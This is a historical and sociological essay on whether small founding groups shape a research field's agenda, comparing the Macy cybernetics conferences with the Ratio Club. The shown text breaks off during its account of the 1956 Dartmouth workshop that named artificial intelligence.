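# How small founding groups shape what a research field studies, and how long their influence lasts

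## Founding groups, gatekeeping and what would count as a lasting effect

A new research field usually starts with a few dozen people who hold the first meetings, agree on a name, find the first funding and pick the first problems. Some of them go on to teach the students and edit the journals. If different people had made those early choices, how different would the field's research be today?

A field might have ended up studying the same problems whoever founded it. The important problems may be plain to anyone who looks, and researchers who start with the wrong ones may correct course within a generation. But part of what a field now treats as obviously central may be central because of who happened to know whom in its first five years. Either could be true of a given field, and telling them apart requires carefully defined terms and a fairly strict standard of evidence.

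### Terms

A founding group is the small set of people who control a field's first meetings, name, money or publications. Any one of these is enough, so the group need not include the field's famous people. In *The Macy Conferences*, Whitaker (2003) re-examined the meetings that made cybernetics widely known and concluded that the two people most critical to them may have been the organisers Lawrence Frank and Frank Fremont-Smith, whom few people now remember.

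A field's research agenda is the set of problems it treats as central and the methods it treats as proper for them. Every field needs one because, as Duede and Evans (2024) point out in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, scientists who share no view of what matters, which data are acceptable and what justifies a claim cannot judge one another's work. But people who share methods, data and collaborators also become less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Any field therefore narrows what it studies to some extent, whoever founds it, and the fact that a young field left things out is not by itself evidence about its founders.

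Gatekeeping means deciding who or what gets into a field's meetings, journals, jobs or funding. The term goes back to a wartime study in 1942, when the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his staff in Iowa interviewed 107 housewives to find out why families ate what they ate. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin reasoned that a family eats most of what reaches its table and that "food does not move by its own impetus," so he asked who let food into each channel (the shop, the garden, the canning jar) and moved it along. Children never controlled a channel, but they influenced the gatekeeper by rejecting what she served. Lewin also noticed that the forces change direction once food passes the gate. A high price discourages a housewife from buying meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her determined not to waste it. Researchers who have built a laboratory around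 a method may well be determined to keep using it for the same reason.

A founder effect is a feature of a field that would have been different if the field had had other founders. The term comes from population genetics, where Ernst Mayr gave the first full account of the effect in 1942. When a few migrants start a new population, they carry only a sample of the original population's genes, and that sample may be unrepresentative. Around 1814 a small group of British colonists settled on the Atlantic island of Tristan da Cunha, and one of them apparently carried a rare gene for retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that destroys sight. In 1961 most of the island's genes still came from 15 ancestors. Researchers tested 232 islanders that year and found that four had the disease, a rate of 1 in 58, compared with about 1 in 4,000 worldwide.

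In a research field too, chance alone can easily leave a minority interest out of the founding group, without anyone excluding it. Suppose the n founders are a random draw from everyone who might have started the field, and a share p of those people care about some problem. The probability that none of the founders cares about it is (1 − p)^n. With twelve founders and a problem that one person in twenty cares about, that is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

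The comparison with genes is imperfect. A researcher can pick up a missing idea by reading a paper, whereas a gene that no colonist carried can arrive only by mutation or with a newcomer. People also change their minds, and founders choose one another, so they are seldom anything like a random sample. The analogy works best for isolation. The first settlers of Tristan kept their genetic influence because so few others came, and Duede and Evans similarly compare research fields to populations that stay apart until exchange becomes difficult. How long a founder effect lasts in a field should then depend a good deal on how freely people and ideas move in and out of it.

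Path dependence is the broader idea that a later outcome depends on early events even after the early conditions have gone. The early event may be a founder's choice, a war or the price of a computer.

### Ways of leaving something out

Founders can keep people or work out of a field by rejecting a person, rejecting a method, defining the subject so that some work falls outside it, or never meeting the people concerned. These often occur together but can have different consequences.

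Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, described a dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh between the city's anatomists and George Combe, a phrenologist who claimed to read people's mental faculties from the shape of their skulls. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Yet physiological psychologists adopted some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, whose work was the basis of phrenology. Counting only the refusals of Combe would therefore overestimate how much science had rejected.

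A group can also turn people away simply because it has too few places. The French Academy has forty seats, so the person with the forty-first strongest claim is always left out. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton listed Descartes, Rousseau and Proust among those who never got in, and he attributed most such exclusions to the fixed number of seats. Founding meetings also have limited places. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, Fremont-Smith originally planned for five guests at each meeting.

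The Edinburgh dispute over method was about measurement. Combe estimated the contours of the skull by touch, and the philosopher William Hamilton objected that phrenology had no definite standard or accepted scale. When a field rejects a method in this way, a researcher who prefers it may still keep his post, even though funders and editors will not fund or publish work that uses it.

Gatekeeping is harder to spot when it works through the definition of a field. Combe told his audiences in 1818 to observe nature and test phrenology for themselves, while the anatomists held that only people with the right training could judge claims about the brain. Once "science" meant what experts could certify, Combe had more or less lost, regardless of what anyone found by examining skulls. Gieryn calls this boundary-work, in which scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to draw a social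 boundary that excludes their rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when he was arguing against the clergy, and as abstract and pure when he was arguing against engineers. If founders describe their field differently depending on whom the description shuts out, the definition is probably a form of gatekeeping. Gieryn thought that specialties within science draw boundaries in the same way, but he asserted this more than he showed it, since his own three cases concern the outer boundary of science.

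When founders invite people they already know, they can exclude others without ever considering them. Lewin observed a similar pattern with food. Some people like to eat live grasshoppers, which Americans do not so much reject as never think of as food. Whitaker found that personal acquaintance, and agreement with a core member's outlook, often determined who came to the cybernetics conferences as a guest. Sociologists call the tendency to select, work with or favour people like oneself homophily. The exclusion it causes may be the most common kind, and it is the hardest to document because it requires no ill will and produces no letter of rejection.

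### Four founding groups

Cybernetics is the study of control, feedback and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948. It became widely known through ten conferences sponsored by the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation between 1946 and 1953 and chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates started the Ratio Club, a smaller group in London that met over dinner to discuss related subjects.

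Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had proposed it the year before.

Effective altruism is a movement to find out how a given amount of resources can help others most, and to act on the findings. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income.

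AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

These four cases are not fully independent. Shannon attended three of the Macy conferences before he helped propose the Dartmouth workshop, and effective altruism and alignment have shared people and donors. The sociology also overlaps with its subject matter, because Lewin belonged to the core group of the Macy conferences until he died in 1947, and Merton attended a side meeting in September 1946.

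### What a claim of founder effect needs

Anyone who says that a field bears the mark of its founders should be able to produce:

- (a) a recorded decision, such as an invitation list, a rejected grant or a definition in a proposal;
- (b) a later difference in the field's problems or methods;
- (c) a route from the decision to the difference;
- (d) a reason to think that the difference would not have arisen anyway.

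Much of the evidence goes no further than (b). Coccia (2018), in *The Laws of the Evolution of Research Fields*, counted papers by discipline in three young fields (the human microbiome, evolutionary robotics and astrobiology) and concluded that a field's development is path-dependent on a critical discipline, which may be the one it started in. Microbiome research began in medicine, immunology and microbiology in 2002, and those disciplines were still among its main contributors through 2017. But research on microbes in the human body would depend on doctors and microbiologists no matter who started it. Three fields are also a small sample for a law, and since Coccia allows the critical discipline to be one that joined later, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the law.

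For (c), two ideas from sociology describe how an early advantage can spread without gatekeeping. Diana Crane studied what she called invisible colleges, networks through which a subgroup of researchers in an area communicates. She found in 1969 that a tie to one or more highly productive scientists brought less productive ones into a large network of influence. If founders are among those highly productive scientists, their tastes can reach people they have never met. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) called her general model highly speculative and her data very limited. The studies behind it also looked at a single point in time, though she thought later work had mostly supported her. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* records the further criticism that the concept leaves open how such networks arise and how their members enforce norms. A founder effect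 would depend on both.

The other idea is Merton's Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution. Merton argued that a famous name also makes a finding more visible, which matters because most scientists read little of the literature. One study he cited found that a given chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. A scientist who becomes eminent by founding a field can therefore keep directing attention long after giving up any formal power. Merton's main evidence was interviews with Nobel laureates, who had little motive to invent an effect that benefits them. But they described credit for particular papers, and extending the effect to a whole field's choice of topics is an inference.

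Most claims are hard to support at (d), where there are three rival explanations: the excluded work was worse, outside conditions such as hardware or money decided the outcome, or the people who stayed wrote the history.

The Edinburgh anatomists who excluded phrenology had careers and authority to protect, as Gieryn argued, but phrenology was also wrong about skulls, and different anatomists would very probably have excluded it too. Cases where the excluded work later succeeded are harder to judge. Later success does not show that a method deserved support at the time, because it may have needed tools that nobody yet had.

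Duede and Evans suggest that roughly this happened in early AI. Researchers in symbolic AI, who built programs from explicit symbols and rules, had early successes that drew interest and money away from neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. This looks like a founder effect, but Duede and Evans add that the computers of the period had too little power, storage and data for neural networks to do well, and that symbolic methods suited those machines. If so, the field might have developed in much the same way under other founders. Both explanations could be partly true. Duede and Evans offer the episode as an illustration and don't try to measure how much each contributed.

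The fullest sociological account of how new fields start also includes outside conditions. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treated new fields as organised efforts to change what a discipline does, against resistance from people already in it. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars have complaints about the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to money, jobs and places where members can meet recruits, and when members frame its ideas to suit the concerns of people in the field. The theory is useful here because one can ask whether the founders created each condition or it already existed.

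In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel called the belief that the best new ideas drive science common but largely mistaken, and said that ideas win when their champions organise support. Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI, which Muehlhauser then ran, so the founders of one of these fields were reading this sociology while they built it. Frickel conceded that case studies, on which the theory mostly rests, cannot establish his claim in general, and asked for comparisons across disciplines and countries. The best evidence for (d) would also be a comparison of that sort, between two groups with the same tools but different founders, whose agendas then diverged.

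The remaining rival explanation is a problem with the records. Whitaker called the usual story of cybernetics' origins a "mythology", meaning a simplified and overly rosy account. He thought the main themes were already recognisable at a meeting in 1942, four years before the conferences usually credited with them, and might have spread without those conferences, though more slowly. This is hard to check because almost no documents survive from the first five conferences. The main source for the first three is a summary that McCulloch, the chairman, put together after the third.

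## Choosing the members: the Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

Historians know fairly well who attended even the poorly documented early Macy conferences. For the Ratio Club, they also have the letters in which John Bates chose the members. The two groups took up much the same ideas within a few years of each other but chose people by different rules, so comparing them is close to what we need to test for a founder effect. Four social scientists attended the first Macy conference in New York, whereas the Ratio Club in London never included any.

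### The Macy core group and its guests

A core group attended the Macy conferences regularly, and guests were invited to particular meetings. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, which draws mainly on histories by Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, lists 21 core members and one guest at the first conference in March 1946. According to the society, six of the 21 had been at the 1942 meeting that Whitaker singled out: McCulloch, Frank, Fremont-Smith, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Wiener was not at the 1942 meeting, but Rosenblueth presented a theory that the two of them had worked out with the engineer Julian Bigelow. It explained purposeful behaviour by feedback, in which an animal or machine keeps correcting its actions according to their results.

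The organisers wanted a mixture of disciplines, but Whitaker observed in his essay for the American Society for Cybernetics that most participants over the ten conferences came from neuroscience or psychology. Five of the six people who later joined the core group were psychologists or psychiatrists. At the first conference, Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann said their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended.

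Some guests were in effect being considered for the core group. Erik Erikson, a psychoanalyst who studied children, spoke in March 1947, and Bateson wanted him to join. Other members found his approach too loose and blocked him from joining, and Erikson disliked the group's interest in machines. Von Neumann had the geneticist Max Delbrück invited in 1948 and expected him to keep attending. The conference spent its whole first day on language, and Delbrück never came back. He told Heims in the 1960s that it was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane," although his annoyance may have grown by then.

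The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler also came once, in October 1947, and argued that the brain perceives through continuous fields. McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician, attacked the theory as having no empirical basis. They had their own theory, having shown in 1943 that networks of simple on-off units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, could carry out logical operations. Molly Harrower, a core member and a colleague of Köhler's, was so disappointed by how the group received him that she threatened to resign, and she had left by 1949. So the people missing from the later conferences include some whom the group rejected and some who chose to leave.

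Other guests also became insiders. Hans-Lukas Teuber came in 1947 on a core member's recommendation and joined the core group the next year. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian engineer who still spoke limited English, gave a talk on memory in March 1949, and the members made him editor of the proceedings.

Recollections of who belonged are unreliable. Jerome Lettvin, a young neurophysiologist close to McCulloch and Pitts at the time, recalled in *Warren and Walter* a group that spent a week each year at an inn in Princeton, and he counted Ross Ashby among its members. But nine of the ten conferences took place in New York, they lasted two or three days, and Ashby, an English psychiatrist who later became one of the best-known cyberneticians, attended only one, in 1952. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) also places Ashby at the conferences of the late 1940s.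 Whitaker warned about this kind of mythology, in which people who became famous later are remembered as founders.

Lettvin also recalled that he and Oliver Selfridge, another young researcher, once turned up uninvited with a made-up excuse about sex hormones, and the members politely threw them out. The story may well be true, but the only evidence for it is his recollection.

### What the social scientists were there for

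Bateson thought the new ideas solved a problem his own subject never had, which was how a future goal can explain what people do now. In a 1976 interview, reposted as *first and second order cybernetics* (2018), he said that he asked Fremont-Smith for a conference within two or three days of returning from overseas in 1945, and that Fremont-Smith replied that he had just arranged one, with McCulloch as chairman. Mead, also interviewed, reminded him that he and McCulloch had corresponded about it during the war, which Bateson had forgotten. The details are uncertain, but at least two of the social scientists clearly wanted the conferences to happen.

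The mathematicians seem to have regarded the social scientists more as an audience. *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind* (Kay, 2001) quotes an April 1945 letter in which von Neumann advised Wiener to "propagandize everybody who is a reasonable potential support." Von Neumann was writing about the new field in general, but his advice fits Whitaker's view that the conferences mainly spread existing ideas, most of all to social scientists.

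Membership didn't give the social scientists an equal say over methods. Paul Lazarsfeld, the only sociologist in the core group, asked at the first conference for a separate meeting where social scientists could learn the new concepts. He got it, and he had dropped out of the main series by 1950. Lawrence Kubie and Alex Bavelas stayed, but each gave up part of the approach he had brought. Kubie, a psychiatrist, kept presenting psychoanalytic work, and Pitts repeatedly objected that he could find no coherent theory in it. By 1952 Kubie was playing down the theory and describing himself as a sort of naturalist who observed emotions. Bavelas, who studied small groups, arrived as a follower of Köhler and Lewin. By 1951 he had moved towards the vocabulary of information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematical account of how much a message can convey.

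Dupuy sorted the conferences' discussions by topic, and the *Summary* reproduces his count. Of about 54 discussions, 17 concerned whether a logic machine was a good model of both brains and computers, which was McCulloch's main interest. Eleven were about human and social communication, and 7 were about neurosis and mental illness. The figures are rough because Dupuy chose the categories himself and barely defined them. Still, social and psychiatric subjects took up roughly a third of the discussions, although the mathematicians in the group were openly scornful of how people studied those subjects.

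### How Bates chose the Ratio Club

Husbands and Holland, in *The Ratio Club*, reconstructed the London group from Bates's papers and interviews with surviving members. Bates, who worked at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases, went to a symposium in Cambridge on the mechanisms of animal behaviour in July 1949. On 27 July he wrote to Grey Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity in Bristol, to propose a dining club.

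The letter contains most of the rules. Bates thought the essentials were "a closed and limited membership and a post-prandial situation." He knew roughly fifteen people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared" (*Cybernetics*, 1948), and he listed most of them, mainly his friends and associates. He wanted a few more engineers "of the right sort," but the ones he knew well were "a little too senior and serious."

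The rule about Wiener's book had some basis in fact. During the war the British government had put many biologists to work on radar, where they learned about feedback and signals from engineers, and Ashby had published on self-correcting systems in 1940. But Bates applied the rule loosely. On 3 August he invited John Westcott, a doctoral student who had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory, and asked only that members had been "thinking 'Cybernetics'" before the book came out. He told Westcott he wanted fifteen to twenty people, half of them physiologists and psychologists with "electrical leanings" and half engineers with an interest in biology.

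Everyone Bates invited accepted. At the first meeting, on 14 September 1949, he told the seventeen members that he had drawn them from his network of friends, so the selection was somewhat arbitrary. He pointed out that they included no sociologists, no northerners and no professors. Only the exclusion of professors became a rule. A British professor usually ran a department and had great power over junior colleagues' careers, so the members agreed that anyone senior enough to inhibit discussion was ineligible and that a member who became a professor should resign.

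The club had no northerners until later that evening, when John Pringle and Thomas Gold proposed Alan Turing, who worked at Manchester, and the members agreed unanimously. Pringle had already suggested adding a mathematician to keep the biologists in order. Philip Woodward, a second mathematician, joined soon afterwards, along with the Cambridge physiologist William Rushton. Rushton was 48 and had tutored two of the members, so the club could accept a more senior man if its members liked him.

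I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked under Turing on wartime codebreaking, came to the Ratio Club as Bates's guest in December 1950 to hear Turing speak. Afterwards he apologised for talking too much and asked whether anyone would object to his joining. Bates replied that the club had no formal procedures, but that he was in favour and hoped the others would agree. Good became the 21st member. Bates then closed the list, partly because the room was small and partly because he had firm ideas about who would maintain the club's atmosphere.

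In 1952 Ashby tried to reopen the Ratio Club's membership by proposing J. Z. Young, a leading anatomist who had already attended several meetings as a guest. D. A. Sholl, who worked in Young's department, protested in a letter to Bates that members could exchange ideas freely because "questions of academic status do not arise." Young did not become a member. Ashby also wanted to turn the club into a formal society with a more open membership, perhaps called the Cybernetics Society, but the other members resisted that too.

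Husbands and Holland also describe the club as all male. They don't report Bates remarking on this, and nothing in the letters they quote suggests that he considered any women for membership. The Macy core group included two women at its first conference.

### What the members talked about

The Ratio Club and the first Macy core group both had 21 members. Sorting them by main field gives the following rough comparison.

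| Main field | Macy core group, March 1946 | Ratio Club, final list |
|---|---|---|
| Brain and nervous system | 5 | 8 |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 4 | 4 |
| Mathematics, physics and engineering | 5 | 9 |
| Social science | 4 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Several people fit in more than one row. Gold, for example, was a physicist working on a theory of hearing in a zoology department. But apart from the social scientists and the three others (an ecologist, a philosopher and Fremont-Smith), the two groups had a fairly similar make-up.

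Husbands and Holland list 38 known meetings of the club, one of which Bates had to cancel. At six early meetings, members introduced their own work. The later titles are mostly about nerves, perception, probability, information theory and machines that learn or adapt. They include *Noise in the Nervous System*, *Educating a Digital Computer*, *The Size of Eyes* and *Pattern Recognition*. None is about society, the economy or human language. The closest is a December 1951 discussion, opened by a psychiatrist, of whether ethics could have a scientific basis. The members did have wider interests, since they gave one evening to telepathy and another to the state of the universe.

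One member, Ashby, did want to discuss social questions. In May 1950 he circulated 28 suggested topics, four of which concerned economics or government, including how to reorganise the civil service on cybernetic lines. Husbands and Holland identify sixteen of the 28 as topics that members took up in talks or discussions, and none of the four is among them. A random choice of sixteen would have left out all four only about 2% of the time. Husbands and Holland were giving examples, not a complete tally, so this calculation is only suggestive. But it looks as though a topic needed more than one enthusiast, and a club with a few economists or sociologists might have supplied them.

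### Did membership decide the agenda?

Husbands and Holland think the difference in scope helps explain the distinct character of British cybernetics. In their account, a neurologist started the British club because he thought the new ideas would help explain the nervous system, while in America a small group of mathematicians, engineers and brain scientists passed the ideas to social scientists through Frank, Mead and Bateson.

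Both groups may simply have discussed what their members already cared about, in which case the membership lists reflect interests that would have shaped the two national fields anyway. Bates's recruits were working on nerves and machines before he wrote to them. Mead and Bateson were excited about feedback in 1942, four years before the core group existed. Husbands and Holland name no British social scientist who asked to join the club and was turned down, and it is unclear how many would have wanted to join.

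McCulloch's role in both groups suggests that the organisers' choices still mattered. He chaired the Macy conferences and gave the opening talk at the Ratio Club. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, argue that the club's focus suited his preoccupations better than the "more intellectually sprawling" group in New York did. If his interests had determined the Macy membership, that group would probably have looked more like the Ratio Club. Its breadth more likely came from Frank, who had a long-standing interest in child development, and Fremont-Smith, who hoped the conferences would help unify the sciences.

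The membership seems to have made little difference on technical questions. In 1952 Ashby told the Macy group that a chess-playing machine could use random moves to outplay its designer. Bigelow and the engineer Jerome Wiesner objected that random search has no advantage over systematic search, and may take longer because it can repeat itself. W. E. Hick, a psychologist in the Ratio Club, then made the same objection in print. People with similar training had found the same flaw on both sides of the Atlantic. Ashby conceded in his journal that his emphasis on randomness was misplaced.

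Later developments also count against a strong founder effect in Britain. By the late 1950s Stafford Beer, who was largely self-taught and had never belonged to the club, was applying cybernetics to industrial management. Westcott, who had been a member, later applied control theory to economics, and the Treasury used models his team built. The social applications that the club had ignored therefore appeared in Britain anyway. In America, by contrast, Umpleby traces one of the four research traditions that came out of the conferences to Mead and Bateson personally. Being in the core group probably helped them spread the ideas, though both were eminent enough to have done so without it.

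The comparison has other weaknesses. The two groups were not independent, since McCulloch invited four Ratio Club members to Macy conferences between 1950 and 1953. They were also funded differently, with a foundation paying for the Macy series and Ratio Club members paying about five shillings an evening plus train fares. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that the choice of members affected what each group discussed while it met, and that in Britain this did not prevent others from taking up the missing subjects within a decade or so.

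### The case for closure, and its cost

In his letter, Sholl gave the members' own argument for keeping the club closed. He wrote that he could speak without being on his guard, and that the meetings were one of the most important factors in developing his work. Other members also benefited from this freedom. Turing described his theory of how patterns form in living things before he had published it. Gold recalled that at the time no other group understood his theory of hearing. When Ashby argued in 1950 about how much information an animal's genes must contain, Gold refuted him by pointing out that a small amount could set off a very complicated process of growth.

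The Ratio Club most clearly affected the career of Horace Barlow. He was a doctoral student when Bates sent him an invitation and copies of Shannon's papers, which were hard to get in Britain. Barlow learned more of Shannon's theory from Woodward's talks and used it to argue that the senses compress what they send to the brain. In 2001 he described much of his later work "as flowing from those evening meetings." He was recalling events from fifty years earlier, but his papers from 1953 onwards fit his account. He might well have come across Shannon's work a few years later without the club.

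It is less clear that the ban on professors produced the free argument. The Macy group had many eminent members, and they argued without much restraint. In a memoir written decades later, von Foerster said that Bigelow interrupted almost every sentence of Ashby's chess talk until McCulloch stopped him. The published transcript, which von Foerster edited, does not show this, but it does show Bigelow and Wiesner making twelve of the fourteen comments afterwards. The ban did prevent the awkwardness of a man contradicting his own head of department. This benefited someone in Sholl's position, who could not have had the same protection in a society with open membership.

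The Macy conferences were also heavily curated and held behind closed doors, according to *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022). The two groups differed more in how much of their discussion reached outsiders. Von Foerster and his co-editors published the last five Macy conferences, mostly as edited transcripts, and outsiders could read them within a year or two. No one kept detailed records of the Ratio Club's discussions, so it could influence the field only through its own members. Members talked of writing a book together, "on the lines of 'Cybernetics', but somewhat tidier," and never wrote it.

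Because its membership was closed, the club also couldn't replace people who lost interest. By the end of 1951, at least half the members had missed each of the previous three meetings, mostly those who lived outside London. Woodward had to use his annual leave to attend. Bates proposed several remedies, including doubling the membership, and the members chose to hold fewer, longer meetings. This worked for a while, but the club met only three times in 1954 and twice in 1955, and then stopped. Nine people came to a reunion in November 1958, and Bates recorded Ashby, who had wanted a larger society, as absent "with expressed lack of interest." Those present suggested some younger members, including the psychologist Richard Gregory, but nothing came of it, and the club never met again.

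Husbands and Holland take a kinder view, that the club stopped once it had served its purposes. Seven members were or became Fellows of the Royal Society, and members wrote 14 of the 22 full papers in the first issue of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. Two members, Albert Uttley and Donald MacKay, later ran interdisciplinary groups. But most members were talented before they joined, and Bates had picked them for their talent, so their success is weak evidence that a closed club was the best way to build a field.

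The American group did better at finding successors, though only for a time. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* describes a network that lasted for three decades after the conferences. It was based mainly at the Research Laboratory of Electronics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which von Foerster founded in 1958. Von Foerster had entered the core group as a guest. He met Ashby when Ashby was a guest in 1952, and later brought him to Illinois as a professor. The group would have missed both men if it had closed its list in 1946.

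Even so, cybernetics never became an established discipline in American universities. Umpleby reports that most of its teaching programmes closed when their founders retired or died, and he suggests that established departments saw such fields as a threat. Letting in new members made the American network last longer but did not secure it permanent university posts.

### Wiener's break with McCulloch and Pitts

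In 1951 McCulloch gave up a full professorship of psychiatry at Illinois to become a research associate at MIT. At Pitts's urging, Wiener and Wiesner had invited him along with Lettvin and the physiologist Patrick Wall. McCulloch wanted to learn more mathematics under Wiener's guidance and to have him as a critic. By Lettvin's account, Wiener cut off all relations with the group in 1952.

Lettvin attributed the break to a personal misunderstanding that Wiener's family manipulated, but declined to say what it was about. He belonged to the group that Wiener abandoned, so his account gives only one side. None of the explanations involves a scientific disagreement.

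Kay and Lettvin agree that the planned collaboration never took place, and this is the best-documented consequence of the quarrel. The quarrel cannot have caused Wiener's absence from the Macy conferences, because he and von Neumann had already stopped attending by March 1951. The conferences continued without them for three more meetings under the title "Cybernetics," which von Foerster had borrowed from Wiener's book.

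The break may also have changed what McCulloch studied. Lettvin wrote that from 1952 McCulloch lost interest in the mathematics of continuous processes, which Wiener worked on, and turned more and more to logic. The timing fits, but McCulloch had been looking for a new kind of logic before he moved to MIT, so he might have turned to logic anyway.

Pitts's decline is the best-known part of the story and the hardest to assess. He had worked with Wiener since 1943, and between 1944 and 1951 moved from logic towards Wiener's problems. Lettvin said that Pitts declined steadily after the break, destroyed all the work he had done under Wiener, and wrote almost nothing after about 1958. Kay gives a similar account, but she relied partly on Lettvin, so the two are not independent. She also mentions that several psychiatrists at the Macy conferences thought Pitts's behaviour was psychotic, which suggests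 that he may have been ill for other reasons. Pitts also kept working for some years after the break. He worked on a study of the spinal cord that appeared in 1955, and he was an author, with Lettvin, McCulloch and Humberto Maturana, of the famous 1959 paper "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain".

Pitts had been studying large networks whose units were connected at random. He destroyed the work, so nobody can say how much it would have mattered. The main account of his results comes from Lettvin, who admitted that he didn't understand them when Pitts showed them to him.

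The network continued around McCulloch, who stayed at MIT until 1969. Young researchers kept joining him, including Jack Cowan, who became a leading figure in the mathematics of neural networks. Wiener had lost his closest link to that work by 1955, when John McCarthy named another new field "artificial intelligence", partly to keep his distance from Wiener.

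## Naming the field: the Dartmouth workshop of 1956

The story that McCarthy chose the name to get away from Wiener comes from McCarthy himself, in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and sociologists. He wrote that one reason for the new term was to escape association with cybernetics, which he thought concentrated too much on analog feedback (control by continuously varying signals). He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a "guru" or argue with him.

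A field's name can exclude people even if nobody rejects their papers or refuses to invite them, because researchers use the name to judge whether their own work belongs. They also associate it with whoever made it famous. In 1955, a meeting on cybernetics would have been a meeting on Wiener's subject, whereas "artificial intelligence" was not yet associated with anyone. Cybernetics included both animals and machines, while the new name covered only machines. But it described them by what they should achieve, so a machine modelled on nerve cells qualified as easily as one that followed logical rules.

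McCarthy thought that an earlier title had discouraged the kind of work he wanted. In 1952 he and Shannon began soliciting papers for a book, and Shannon insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*, automata being abstract machines that follow fixed rules. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled that many of the papers "seemed pedestrian to me," so when he named the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast." *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes a fuller account from Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*. According to that account, most of the papers were about automata in the narrowest mathematical sense, while McCarthy had hoped for work on language and on machines that play games. The title may well have put off people who did such work, but he and Shannon also chose whom to ask, and McCorduck thought that the book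 contained many significant papers.

### How far to trust McCarthy's memory

McCarthy wrote both statements more than thirty years after the events. The computer file of the first dates from April 1987, and his draft of the review from July 1988. He said he had not looked at documents or interviewed anyone for the 1987 piece. He told the *Automata Studies* story somewhat earlier, to McCorduck for a book first published in 1979.

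He got some details wrong. He remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but the budget in the proposal comes to $13,500. In 1987 he doubted the group had spent all the money it received and blamed poor attendance on the grant's late arrival, but in a 2011 interview he said the foundation had given far too little. His memory of a motive may be no more reliable. Cybernetics had also become easy to dismiss by 1988, when artificial intelligence was a much larger field.

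McCarthy did have a scientific reason for wanting a separate name. In his review he wrote that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to emphasise publicly that the key was to program computers rather than build special machines, and that Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. The documents from 1955 partly support this. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) argued in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have." But McCarthy was rather unfair to cybernetics when he reduced it to analog feedback, since logic machines had been a frequent topic at the Macy conferences.

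The popular account of the name leaves out the scientific reason for it. Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI*, for example, attributes the name to "ego and competitiveness." If rivalry with the cyberneticians had been the main motive, the organisers would probably have kept them away from Dartmouth.

### The invitations and the attendance

The best evidence on this comes from Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which uses letters from the Rockefeller Foundation's files and the notes of two participants, Trenchard More and her husband, Ray Solomonoff.

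In June 1955 McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research. According to Grace Solomonoff, seven names came up: Rochester, Minsky, von Neumann, Ashby, Donald MacKay, the psychologist Donald Hebb, and Oliver Selfridge. Four of the seven had close ties to cybernetics. Von Neumann had been in the Macy core group, Ashby and MacKay were in the Ratio Club, and Selfridge was connected to Wiener's circle.

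The four organisers sent the foundation their proposal on 2 September 1955. They wanted ten men to spend two months on seven topics, including language, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thinking. They listed neither cybernetics nor feedback as a topic, but they kept much of the subject matter. Under the third topic, "neuron nets," they cited work by Pitts and McCulloch and by Albert Uttley of the Ratio Club. Their personal plans also drew on ideas familiar to cyberneticians. Shannon offered to study brain models and networks in which information flows around closed loops. Minsky wanted to continue designing a machine that learns by trial and error. Rochester had so far put most of his effort into finding out how the brain produces original ideas, in order to copy it.

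The organisers also chose whom to invite, based on their own "estimate of the individual's potential contribution." Friendship helped people get invited, as it had with the Ratio Club. Minsky recommended his friend Ray Solomonoff, who worked for a company in New York, as a "best buy." He told the other organisers that Solomonoff recorded other people's ideas so thoroughly in his notebooks that the project's report might need little further writing.

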